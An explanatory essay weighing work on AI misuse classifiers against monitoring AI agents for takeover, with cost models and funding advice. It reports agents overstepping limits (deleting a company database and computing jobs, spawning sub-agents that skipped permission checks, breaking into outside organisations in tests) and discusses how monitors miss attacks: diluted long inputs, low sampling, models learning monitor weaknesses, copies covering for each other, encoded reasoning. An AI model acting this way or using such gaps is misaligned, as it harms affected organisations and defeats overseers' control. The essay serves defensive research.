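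The demand predates the attack on Hugging Face. AIR's founders started the company in February 2026, and Rein launched its product in January. *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents* (Dina, 2026) appeared on 18 June, nearly a month before the break-in. Large companies were already using more agents than their security teams could count, and were worried about what those agents might leak. The attack may have helped the later start-ups raise money, but the market would probably have existed without it.

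The size of the market is harder to determine. Market Business News reports Rein's claim that its revenue has grown eightfold and its number of customers fivefold since January. Rein didn't reveal the actual figures, so the fivefold growth could mean an increase from two customers to ten. Rein names two well-known customers, the data company Dun & Bradstreet and the insurer Lemonade.

AIR's product is the least relevant to takeover. It protects agents from outsiders who hide instructions in the add-ons agents use. AIR says it found add-ons that impersonated Anthropic and OpenAI and could run any code on a company's systems. Such attacks are a serious problem, but they come from human criminals, and an AI that itself wanted to do harm would not need malicious instructions from anyone.

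Kontext's product does apply to an agent's own decisions. Before an agent acts, the software checks the agent's identity, its task, the action it is attempting and the system that would be affected. It can then block the action. Co-founder Jens Ernstberger, quoted by Tech.eu, points out that an agent can log in properly, use an approved tool and still do something nobody authorised. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in much this way.

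Pretxt comes closest to a takeover-relevant monitor, because it is designed to catch agents that go wrong even without an attacker. *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer* (Wheatley, 2026) gives examples such as an agent that skips a required step or invents an exception to the rules to make its task easier. Pretxt intervenes when an agent starts to deviate and tries to correct it.

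But its founders rejected OpenAI's method of using a second language model as a judge, because it would be slow and expensive and involve too much guesswork. Their product instead applies fairly fixed rules within milliseconds, which the company says is up to 60 times faster. This suits a business that handles thousands of refunds an hour, but it also means that commercial pressure is pushing the product away from the kind of monitor that could notice suspicious reasoning.

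Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring vendor Coralogix, takes a similar view in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. He argues that companies need a reliable record of what information the agent had, what it was allowed to do, what it did and what happened next, but don't need to see the model's internal reasoning. He also found that requiring a person to approve every action on live systems made agents nearly useless, so his team requires approval only for dangerous actions.

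Most customers care about the consequences of an AI agent's actions. If an agent gives someone the wrong refund, the shop wants the money back and has little interest in the agent's motives. But a record of harmful consequences only helps after some harm has occurred. An AI that behaves perfectly until it has a real chance to escape would have an excellent record until then.

### Which parts now have a buyer

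The table compares what each group's monitors are meant to detect with what monitoring against AI takeover requires. The entries describe what the companies say their systems do, because there are hardly any independent tests.

| What a monitor must detect | Start-ups' products | OpenAI's and Anthropic's own monitors | Who pays in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent doing something it has no permission for | Yes, this is their main purpose | Yes | Many companies, and the developers |
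| An agent breaking company rules with no attacker involved | Yes, especially Pretxt | Yes | Some companies, and the developers |
| A new model escaping from training or tests | No, they protect companies that use agents | Yes, with much wider coverage since July | The developers, and perhaps outside testers |
| Agents secretly working together | None advertises this | OpenAI is adding it to its rules for raising alarms | OpenAI |
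| Sabotage in work the agent is allowed to do | Only if it breaks a written rule | OpenAI looks for it | OpenAI, and perhaps other developers |
| Deception that the model's notes reveal | No | OpenAI looks for it | The developers |
| Deception that the model's notes don't reveal | No | No reliable method yet | Mainly those who fund safety research |

The first two rows have an ordinary commercial market. Companies suffer the damage when an agent deletes their data or breaks their rules, so they have the same reason to buy protection against this as against a chatbot leaking secrets. They are also likely to face more pressure soon. Under30CEO expects insurers and large customers to start asking about agent controls within the next few quarters. A safety-motivated engineer who stopped working on classifiers to build permission checks would be moving from one funded product to another.

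The next four rows also have buyers, but very few. They are the same companies that pay for weapons classifiers, and their reasons are similar. An escape could damage their reputation and delay their most valuable models. The start-ups' customers have no reason to pay for this monitoring, because the agents run on somebody else's computers.

Only the last row fits premise 4 as its supporters usually mean it. None of the five start-ups sells such a monitor, and one would be hard to sell. A buyer could measure how often a product stopped a forbidden deletion, but would struggle to tell whether it could recognise an AI that was hiding its aims. The vendor could train models to deceive and show that the product worked on them, but the customer might never encounter a model like that, or might already have one and not know.

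Independent checks of the developers' monitors are also scarce. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic plans to have METR review its own incident. These reviews come after something has gone wrong and need the developer's cooperation. The audits that Illinois will require may confirm only that a company has the monitor it promised.

Whether monitoring is still more neglected than misuse classifiers depends on which parts of each we compare. Permission controls for agents now attract more interest from investors than filters for disguised questions about pathogens ever did. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes what it spends on weapons classifiers or on monitoring its own agents, so outsiders can't tell which gets more. The old staff estimates were too vague to answer this even for 2025, and they predate the changes of 2026.

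The two largest spenders may also be unusual. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open-weight ones, will soon be about as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Their developers will also run agents in training and tests. OpenAI had monitors before its incident but didn't switch them on where they were needed, so a smaller company that has had no scandal of its own may well have no monitors.

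## How far misuse work carries over to monitoring AI systems

Someone who thinks monitoring is the more neglected problem could still have a reason to build misuse classifiers if the work also teaches people how to monitor AI systems. Greenblatt called this transfer the main argument for misuse safeguards.

Methods, infrastructure and habits can all carry over from misuse work to monitoring AI systems. Any company can learn a method, such as a way to find one bad message among a million, from a published paper. The software and stored records that a monitor needs normally stay inside one company. Habits and rules determine who answers an alert at night and who can stop a test.

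Monitoring teams could have learned some of the methods they share with misuse teams from earlier research, so misuse work shouldn't be credited with all of them. For example, both kinds of team run a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites a machine-learning paper that did this in 2001.

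### Summarising an agent's work for a reviewer

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. If a user asked it to click a button, a classifier that judged one exchange at a time couldn't distinguish website testing from click farming, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe Anthropic's solution in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*.

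A language model first summarises each exchange in a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), though the exchange itself can contain hundreds of thousands. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It describes the pattern across them, rates the harm, and cites the exchanges that support its rating. If a human reviewer finds the report worrying, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others before deciding whether to warn or ban the user.

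Anthropic's staff compared the summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Apart from the work of known testers, the worst behaviour they found was a limited amount of advertising spam.

The model's instructions describe known harms but also tell it to flag anything else that is obviously harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions didn't describe. This catch-all instruction is particularly useful for monitoring AIs, because nobody can list in advance everything a misaligned AI might do.

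A year later, Anthropic was using a similar tool to monitor its own coding agent, Claude Code, according to its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For more than 90% of employees, Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common false alarms and summarised the rest in stages. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

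By April, the pipeline had grown and was sending about 50 transcripts a week to reviewers. In its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called part of it a "hierarchical summarization tool", the same name the misuse team had used for its own tool. Reuse seems likely, since the two tools come from the same company and have the same name and much the same steps. But Anthropic doesn't say that one came from the other, and both could draw on older research into summarising summaries.

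The misuse team's accuracy figures don't apply when its tool is used to monitor AI systems. To test the later stages of the new pipeline, Anthropic slipped five transcripts from a practice attack into a day's traffic. Four reached a reviewer, but with so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The pipeline also failed to pass on two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage had flagged both, but the later stages were set up to find more dangerous behaviour.

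### Reading the model's internal activity

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. As a model reads a request, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and averages the results:

score = (1/n) × Σ w · x_j

Here, n is the number of tokens, x_j is the list of activations for token j, and w is the list of weights. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute a language model would need to judge the request.

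Averaging works badly on long inputs because 50 harmful tokens that an attacker hides among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code barely change the average. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a probe that calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. They compared it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model asked to judge each request.

| | Simple probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
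|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests missed | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attack requests in very long inputs missed | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks that build up over several messages missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks disguised as part of a story missed | 48% | 42% | 21% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The best results came from using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error were wide.

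The result on long inputs is relevant to monitoring because an agent that works for hours produces a very long transcript. Anthropic's monitors, which are language models rather than probes, also do worse on long inputs. In one difficult test, its current monitor caught 87% of the attacks. It caught 63% when Anthropic put 200,000 harmless tokens before each attack, and 32% when Anthropic added another 200,000 after it. Anthropic notes that the last test is less like real use, where the monitor runs many times during a task.

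The trained probe itself is useless for monitoring AI systems. It learned to recognise requests that security experts had labelled as attacks, but an AI can decide to sabotage something without receiving a harmful request. Somebody would have to train a new probe on examples of AIs deceiving people or sabotaging work.

Probes are still promising for the hardest case, a model whose notes look innocent, because they don't depend on what the model writes. In a 2026 study of weapons classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so each could catch things the other missed. Their probe also flagged more harmless science questions. Probes might not work as well on hidden aims, which may not leave a recognisable trace in the activations.

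### Cheap screening and where to set the alarm

According to Anthropic's announcement, its newer weapons classifiers add only about 1% to the cost of running a model because a cheap first stage screens everything. In the pipeline for Claude Code, an expensive model instead checked a sample of the agent's actions, and a cheaper one sorted through the actions it flagged.

Sampling saves money but leaves large gaps. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of the company's monitors covers 25% of important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. According to the blog post, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

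Suppose an incident takes 100 exchanges, and the monitor picks each with a probability of 0.2%. The chance that it sees at least one is

1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%

A screen that uses little compute, run on all traffic, could do better even if it detected only a third of such incidents. This is probably the most useful method the monitoring team could still borrow from the misuse team, although the monitoring team would first have to train a screen to detect an AI's misbehaviour.

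The method for choosing a threshold also carries over, but the threshold itself doesn't. Kramár and colleagues weight each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors. Flagging an ordinary request has a weight of 50, missing an attack 5, and flagging a legitimate security question 2.

Suppose a cautious setting misses 10% of attacks and flags 0.2% of ordinary requests, while a sensitive one misses 5% and flags 1%. With Google DeepMind's weights, the cautious setting wins by 60 to 75:

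cautious: 50 × 0.2 + 5 × 10 = 60

sensitive: 50 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 75

A false alarm about a company's own agent usually takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and doesn't annoy a customer. If the weight of a false alarm falls from 50 to 5, the totals become 51 and 30, and the sensitive setting is now the better choice. Consistent with this, Anthropic's monitor flags about 1% of the internal traffic it checks, while the company's weapons classifiers refuse only 0.05% of user traffic.

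### Switches, records and the people who answer alarms

A detection method is useful only if it is switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months in chats with contractors paid to rate its models' answers. The gap covered 133 million chats and about 50,000 contractors (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to the blog post on the risk report, the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

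Anthropic's monitoring of agents failed in a similar way. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent meant to delete its own jobs but can't confirm this without a record.

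A company might solve both problems by regularly sending a harmless test message through every route to its models and checking that an alarm goes off. Once the misuse team had built such a test, the monitoring team could adapt it within days.

However, sharing too much infrastructure between misuse safeguards and monitoring of the AI's own behaviour can be dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that the Claude models that broke into outside organisations during security tests were running without the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse. If the setting that disables those safeguards also disables monitoring of the AI's own behaviour, that behaviour will go unmonitored in some of the riskiest tests.

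Stored records can more safely serve both misuse detection and the monitoring of AI systems. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a cyberattack or a weapons project may look harmful only across many requests. Sabotage that an AI spreads over many sessions may also look harmful only when those sessions are viewed together.

People who have handled misuse alerts also know how to sort urgent cases from false alarms and when to escalate to a manager. OpenAI's monitor on its coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, many of them from deliberate tests. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI passed the alerts to its safety oversight and security incident teams.

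But the next steps differ. A misuse team can ban a user, whereas a monitoring team has to undo what the agent did, look for similar actions elsewhere and perhaps change how the company trains its models. Anthropic hasn't tested how well its investigations do this, and expects they might miss subtle misalignment.

### What a monitoring team has to solve for itself

Applying a misuse classifier to an AI agent without adapting it does little to detect the agent's own misbehavior. Anthropic runs its bioweapon monitors on much of its internal traffic, but says they aren't designed to catch sabotage. An agent can weaken a safety test without mentioning pathogens.

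A misuse team can also get realistic examples of misuse. People try to jailbreak chatbots every day, and a security expert can write the kind of request a hacker might send. By contrast, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of records and found no real cases at its highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. That is good news if the monitor works, but it leaves OpenAI with no real cases at that level for training the monitor or measuring its recall.

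Developers therefore invent attacks. Anthropic's February monitor caught 91% of 187 invented cases of subtle misbehaviour. In another test, in April, a monitor that reads only the model's output caught 72% of the invented chains of thought. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the AI policy research institute GovAI, warns that such figures are informative only if the invented attacks resemble real ones. It also argues that outsiders can't yet tell how well the developers' monitoring works overall.

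Monitoring an AI is also difficult because it may have learned how the monitor works from its training data or the company's own code, whereas human attackers usually have to find this out by trial and error. Anthropic left specific weaknesses out of its public reports for this reason. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the pipeline found one strategy that the monitor almost never caught. Attacks written by AI models were much easier to detect, so current models may not be able to exploit such weaknesses reliably.

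If a developer trains a model by penalising it whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to hide its behaviour. Anthropic therefore modified its new classifier for escape attempts before using it in training. A weapons classifier that only screens customers' requests doesn't create this problem.

Misuse defences also benefit from the many answers a novice needs to build a weapon, whereas a misaligned AI might need only one successful action. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview would probably attack more than once if it attacked at all. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and takes each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly one attack is

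n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

If a model has n independent opportunities to attack and attacks at each with probability p, the chance that it attacks exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, and is then about 37% for large n. Anthropic concludes that the model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

But 37% of models would never attack, and only 26% would attack at least twice. Of the models that attack at all, 58% would attack exactly once, and that share would be higher if p were lower. The calculation therefore doesn't support relying on a second chance. The attacks also might not be independent, because a model could deliberately choose when to attack.

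The monitor may also be a copy or close relative of the model it watches. A misaligned model might cover for another version of itself, whereas a weapons classifier has no obvious reason to help a terrorist. Anthropic tested this by having Mythos Preview act as the monitor in situations where it might be tempted to overlook another copy's bad behaviour. Anthropic saw nothing worrying, but Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading, and Anthropic says the situations were probably not very realistic. In practice, Opus 4.6 monitored Mythos Preview, so the monitor was not an exact copy but still came from the same model family.

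### From monitoring back to misuse

Work on monitoring AI systems is most likely to carry over to misuse in the case of cyberattacks. An agent that breaks into a company on a criminal's orders leaves much the same trail as one that does so to pass a test. If Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts were adapted to customers' agents, it might stop a hacker who had convinced the model that an attack on a real target was only an exercise.

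Biology would benefit less, because a dangerous conversation about pathogens may involve no actions for a monitor to check. Customer privacy also limits what developers can reuse. A company can read its own agents' full records, but some customers have contracts that forbid it from keeping their data.

Work on monitoring can also help prevent misuse, so transfer alone is not a reason to choose misuse work over monitoring work. Transfer matters more for people whose skills are better suited to misuse work, or who already work on it. They can choose projects more likely to help with monitoring.

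| Kind of misuse work | Likely transfer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising and reviewing long agent sessions | High | Anthropic already uses much the same design on its own agents |
| Detecting cyberattacks by agents | High | The harmful actions are similar whether a person or the AI chose them |
| Checking that safeguards are on and keeping records | High within one company | Both kinds of monitoring fail if traffic bypasses them |
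| Probes and cheap screening | Medium | The design carries over, but somebody has to train it on new examples |
| Setting thresholds | Medium | The calculation carries over, but the costs of errors differ |
| Responding to alerts | Medium | Sorting alerts is similar, but an AI requires different remedies from a user |
| Writing and labelling questions about weapons | Very low | Sabotage rarely involves this knowledge |
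| Improving general moderation models | Very low | Insults and self-harm have little in common with an AI escaping control |

The ratings are judgments, since nobody has measured how much time any of this work saves a monitoring team. The weapons questions get one of the lowest ratings, even though they are among the hardest misuse work for others to replace. An engineer who wants her work to help with monitoring may therefore have to give up some of the most valuable work on misuse.

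## Comparing one more researcher on each problem

The choice between misuse classifiers and monitoring depends on how large each risk is, how much of it one person can remove, how much of the work others would do anyway, and how much carries over. The calculations below combine these factors. Nobody has measured any of them, so every number is invented and the results can only show which disagreements matter.

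### Two scenarios with opposite answers

The value of a year's work on each problem is

monitoring = takeover risk × share one person removes × (1 − replacement rate)

misuse = misuse risk × share one person removes × (1 − replacement rate) + transfer × monitoring

The last term is the value of what misuse work teaches people who monitor AI systems. The real shares would be tiny, but only their ratio affects the ranking, so the table sets the smaller share at 1.

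| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk | 3 | 1 |
| Misuse risk | 1 | 1 |
| Share one person removes, monitoring | 1 | 1 |
| Share one person removes, misuse | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement rate, monitoring | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Replacement rate, misuse | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Transfer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Value of monitoring** | 3 × 0.8 = **2.4** | 1 × 0.4 = **0.4** |
| **Value of misuse work** | 0.36 + 0.48 = **0.84** | 0.72 + 0.08 = **0.8** |

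The 0.64 comes from the earlier example of a classifier that a company would probably have built a year later. A rate of 0.2 for monitoring might suit research on deception that a model's notes don't reveal, which hardly any company pays for. A rate of 0.6 would be closer for the monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic now run on their own agents. Monitoring is worth almost three times as much as misuse work in scenario A, but only half as much in scenario B.

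### Where the two are equal

Misuse work gets credit for 20% of the value of monitoring, so its direct effect has to match the other 80%:

misuse risk × share × (1 − misuse replacement rate) = 0.8 × value of monitoring

In scenario B, this gives 2 × (1 − r) = 0.8 × 0.4, so r = 0.84. In scenario A, it gives 1 − r = 0.8 × 2.4, so r = −0.92. The same equation gives the break-even rate for monitoring if the misuse rate stays at 0.64.

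| Replacement rate at which the two are equal | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| For misuse work, if the monitoring rate stays the same | −0.92 | 0.84 |
| For monitoring, if the misuse rate stays the same | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A negative rate means that the work leads others to do more. In scenario A, each unit of misuse work would have to bring in almost another unit from somebody else to match monitoring. Without that extra work, monitoring is the better choice even if no company would ever have built the classifier, because misuse work would then be worth only 1.48. So the advice to work on monitoring would still be right even if premise 3 were completely false.

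Premise 3 matters much more in scenario B. If there is an 80% chance that a company would have built the same classifier three months later, the replacement rate is 0.76 and misuse work is the better choice. At 95%, the rate rises to 0.90 and monitoring is better. Few people could say with confidence which probability is closer to the truth.

Changing the inputs from their values in A to those in B, one or two at a time, shows which has the most effect.

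| What changes from scenario A | Monitoring | Misuse work |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk falls from 3 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Misuse work becomes twice as tractable | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Monitoring's replacement rate rises to 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Takeover risk and tractability | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Takeover risk and replacement | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Tractability and replacement | 1.2 | 0.96 |

No single change reverses the order. Two pairs of changes do, and both include the size of takeover risk. That factor has the largest effect here because it changes by a factor of three, while tractability and the share of monitoring that nobody else would do change by a factor of two. People probably disagree about the relative size of the risks by much more than a factor of three. Someone who thinks takeover is 30 times as dangerous as misuse can mostly ignore commercial demand when comparing the two problems.

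Transfer doesn't change which problem ranks higher in either scenario. In scenario B, misuse work ranks higher even without transfer, and in scenario A, transfer would have to reach 0.85 for the two to be equal. The formula also overstates the value of transfer, because it doesn't apply the replacement rate to it. Multiplying the transfer term by 0.36 as well lowers misuse work to 0.53 in scenario A and 0.75 in scenario B but doesn't change the ranking in either.

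### Not knowing which risk is larger

If we give each scenario a 50% chance, monitoring has an average score of 1.4 and misuse work 0.82. Monitoring scores higher unless the chance of scenario A is below about 20%.

This average assumes that misuse risk is 1 in both scenarios, which makes scenario A more dangerous overall and gives it more weight. If takeover risk were 1 in both and misuse risk were only a third in scenario A, the ratio in each scenario would be the same as before, but the averages would be 0.6 and 0.54. Monitoring would then stay ahead only if scenario A were at least 43% likely. Anyone who is unsure which risk is larger therefore has to estimate the size of each risk, not just their ratio.

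### What funders say they will pay for

Several funders have published what they want from researchers. Some of their choices are consistent with the view that sales of guardrail products make misuse research redundant, though none of the funders argues this.

In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research funder Schmidt Sciences gives the clearest refusal. It puts model safeguards such as input and output filtering and constitutional classifiers out of scope, though it does want research on how weaker overseers can control stronger models after deployment. It doesn't explain why it excludes filters, but the same list excludes near-term product engineering, AI policy and watermarking, so it may see filters as engineering rather than basic science.

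Coefficient Giving explained more of its reasoning when it was called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for research in 21 areas, mainly out of concern about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. In the accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), the funder said it cared more about violations that occur when nobody is trying to cause them than about attacks by an adversary. It also wanted to study failures in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, because it expected developers to fix failures caused by incompetence as their models improved. This is a replacement argument, but it concerns incompetence rather than misuse.

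One of Open Philanthropy's favourite topics was encoded reasoning, in which a model hides information in its notes, for instance by choosing between "Sure" and "Alright" to store the result of a calculation. Open Philanthropy thought most researchers had neglected this while studying other ways a model's notes can mislead, and that it was riskier and easier to mitigate than those. Effective altruists compare problems by multiplying the same three factors, which they call neglectedness, importance and tractability.

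But its favourites included some misuse work, such as new ways to find jailbreaks, and it would also pay for methods that make a model forget dangerous virology. It warned that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, so a topic's absence is only weak evidence that it is unimportant.

The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to asking about the replacement rate. Its Challenge Fund gives universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to the institute's *Grants*, proposals should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience as the fund's four areas. The institute evidently thinks companies leave useful misuse research undone.

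The AI Security Institute also leads a larger fund for alignment and control. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences.

| Funding call | Misuse safeguards | Monitoring and control | Asks whether the work would happen anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Excluded | Included | Not among its criteria |
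| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Some, with less interest in deliberate attacks | Included, with tests of control among the favourites | Considers neglect for some topics |
| Challenge Fund | Included | Included | Yes |
| Alignment Project | Outside its scope | Included | Not among its criteria |

The criteria in the last column come from the calls for proposals. Schmidt Sciences (2026) judges proposals on rigour, impact, feasibility, team, cost and fit with its agenda. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* (2025) lists relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. An innovative project is less likely to duplicate somebody else's, but a company might have done the same work a year later anyway.

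These calls complicate premise 4. Research on hidden deception has few commercial buyers, but several funders want to pay for it, so a replacement rate of 0.2 may be too low. They also show how acting on the market argument could undermine it. If every funder excluded filters because companies pay for them, the filter research that companies don't pay for would become more neglected.

### An engineer with a job offer

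Suppose an engineer who has built classifiers gets an offer from a developer's safeguards team. The replacement rate of 0.64 in the scenarios is for a project, but hers depends on who else applied. If the next applicant would achieve five-sixths as much and could start immediately, her rate is 0.83, just below the break-even point in scenario B. A monitoring team would also have other applicants, so she should ask both employers how hard the position is to fill.

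The effect of her taking the classifier job also depends on what the other applicant would do instead. If he would go into monitoring, her choice determines which of them does which job, so what matters is who is better at classifiers relative to monitoring. If he would leave AI safety, the field loses his work when she takes the job.

The formula ignores personal fit, meaning how well a person suits a job. In scenario A, the engineer would have to be about 2.9 times as productive in safeguards as in monitoring to make up the difference. That is possible if the alternative is mathematical research she has never done, but less likely if it is a monitor for coding agents, where she could use what she already knows about setting thresholds and screening a lot of traffic cheaply.

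She should also ask what she would do on the safeguards team. If she would be reviewing long agent sessions for cyberattacks, transfer might be 0.5 instead of 0.2. Misuse work would then score 1.56 in scenario A, and she would need to be only about 1.5 times as productive there.

If takeover worries her more and she has a suitable offer to work on monitoring, she should probably take it. If her only alternative is a job she would do badly, or if the safeguards team has struggled to find anyone, the safeguards job is a good choice. The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* advertises both kinds of job, so applicants don't always have to choose before they apply.

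### A donor choosing between two misuse projects

A donor can fund either a free moderation model or an independent test of several developers' safeguards against biological misuse. Takeover risk doesn't affect this choice much, so the first part of the misuse formula is enough to compare them.

Suppose the moderation model would prevent 1 unit of catastrophic harm and has a replacement rate of 0.9 because companies keep releasing similar models. Suppose also that the test would prevent 4 units if developers fixed the weaknesses it found, that there is a 50% chance they would, and that its replacement rate is 0.4.

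moderation model: 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1

independent test: 4 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2

The moderation model would score only 1 even if nobody else would ever release a comparable one. The test scores higher unless the chance that developers act on it falls below about 4%. The donor should therefore ask the testers how they will get developers to respond, and whether they will test again afterwards.

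The replacement rate depends on which developers they test. The AI Security Institute tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and also attacks other developers' safeguards (*Our Research Agenda*). The British government plans to give it another £120 million, so it will soon be able to do more (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). A donor who pays for another test of Anthropic's classifiers may therefore add little. It would be better to fund tests of developers that the institute doesn't test. A published comparison would also be a better choice, since the institute says some of its work is too sensitive to publish.

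The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab is less likely to make the test redundant than its budget suggests. According to the government's announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the companies' share consists of computing, model credits, access and technical support, so much of it couldn't pay a tester's salary. The lab will begin with early detection of outbreaks, vaccines and treatments, and the announcement doesn't mention testing developers' safeguards.

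However, the Challenge Fund might pay for the same test. The donor could ask the testers to apply there first, then support them if the fund turns them down or the project needs more than £200,000. A rejection may mean that the project is poor, so the donor should ask for the reasons.

The calculation covers only catastrophic misuse. A good moderation model could protect many children and small websites from abuse, and a donor who cares most about that might reasonably prefer to fund one.

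### A graduate student choosing a topic

A doctorate takes several years, so a student has to guess what companies will have built by the time she finishes. By then, general models may well outperform a slightly better moderation model, and start-ups already sell permission checks for agents. Both are therefore poor topics for someone who wants to reduce catastrophic risk.

Research on detecting deception that a model's notes don't reveal is harder for a company to replace. A student could study whether a probe that detects deception in one model still works on another, or whether a model can learn to evade it. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a Schmidt Sciences pilot that offers $300,000 to $1 million for new methods to detect and mitigate deceptive behaviour. The deadline has passed, and the Alignment Project is also closed to new applications, so a student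 starting now would need to find a supervisor who already has a grant or wait for another call for proposals.

The topic may be intractable, and a replacement rate of zero doesn't help if she spends five years on a method that never works. She can reduce this risk by choosing a question whose answer is useful either way. For example, if she showed that probes reliably fail once a model has been trained against them, developers would at least know not to rely on them.

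She should also be careful about building another set of invented attacks. Schmidt Sciences says a common reason proposals fail is that they offer benchmarks without a credible argument for their validity. GovAI had the same worry about the attacks developers invent to test their monitors.

Work on misuse classifiers may still suit a student with a background in virology, because few machine-learning researchers could do the same work. Her best topic might be why classifiers miss disguised technical questions, since a general explanation could help developers that can't afford their own experts. The Challenge Fund might pay for a filter, though Schmidt Sciences probably wouldn't.

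### Ten researchers instead of one

The formula ranks problems by the value of one more person's work, but a large funder or institute has to place many people. If it sends them all to the top-ranked problem, each additional person adds less than the one before.

Imagine ten researchers and two new fields, in which the second person achieves half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The scenarios give the value of the first person in each field. Ignoring the effect of these falling returns on transfer, a funder that always fills the most valuable remaining place would divide them like this:

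| | Monitoring | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 8 | 2 |
| Scenario B | 3 | 7 |

In scenario A, the second misuse researcher is worth 0.42 and the ninth monitoring researcher only 0.27. So even a funder who is certain that monitoring is almost three times as valuable at the start should keep some people on misuse. The best split depends on how quickly returns fall and how many people each field already has.

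A funder may also have advantages that an individual lacks. The AI Security Institute prioritises severe risks, risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and solutions that a government-backed organisation can best deliver. It can work with intelligence agencies and test models before release, so it is unusually well placed to test safeguards against weapons misuse. A charity without that access might do better to study monitoring on open-weight models.

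The institute works on misuse safeguards, control and alignment. It expects today's control methods to become unreliable as AI systems grow more capable, and hopes alignment research will help where control no longer does. In its call for work on AI governance, Coefficient Giving also names both deliberate misuse and loss of control as possible routes to catastrophe. An individual can specialise more than these funders do, as long as enough other people work on the other problems.
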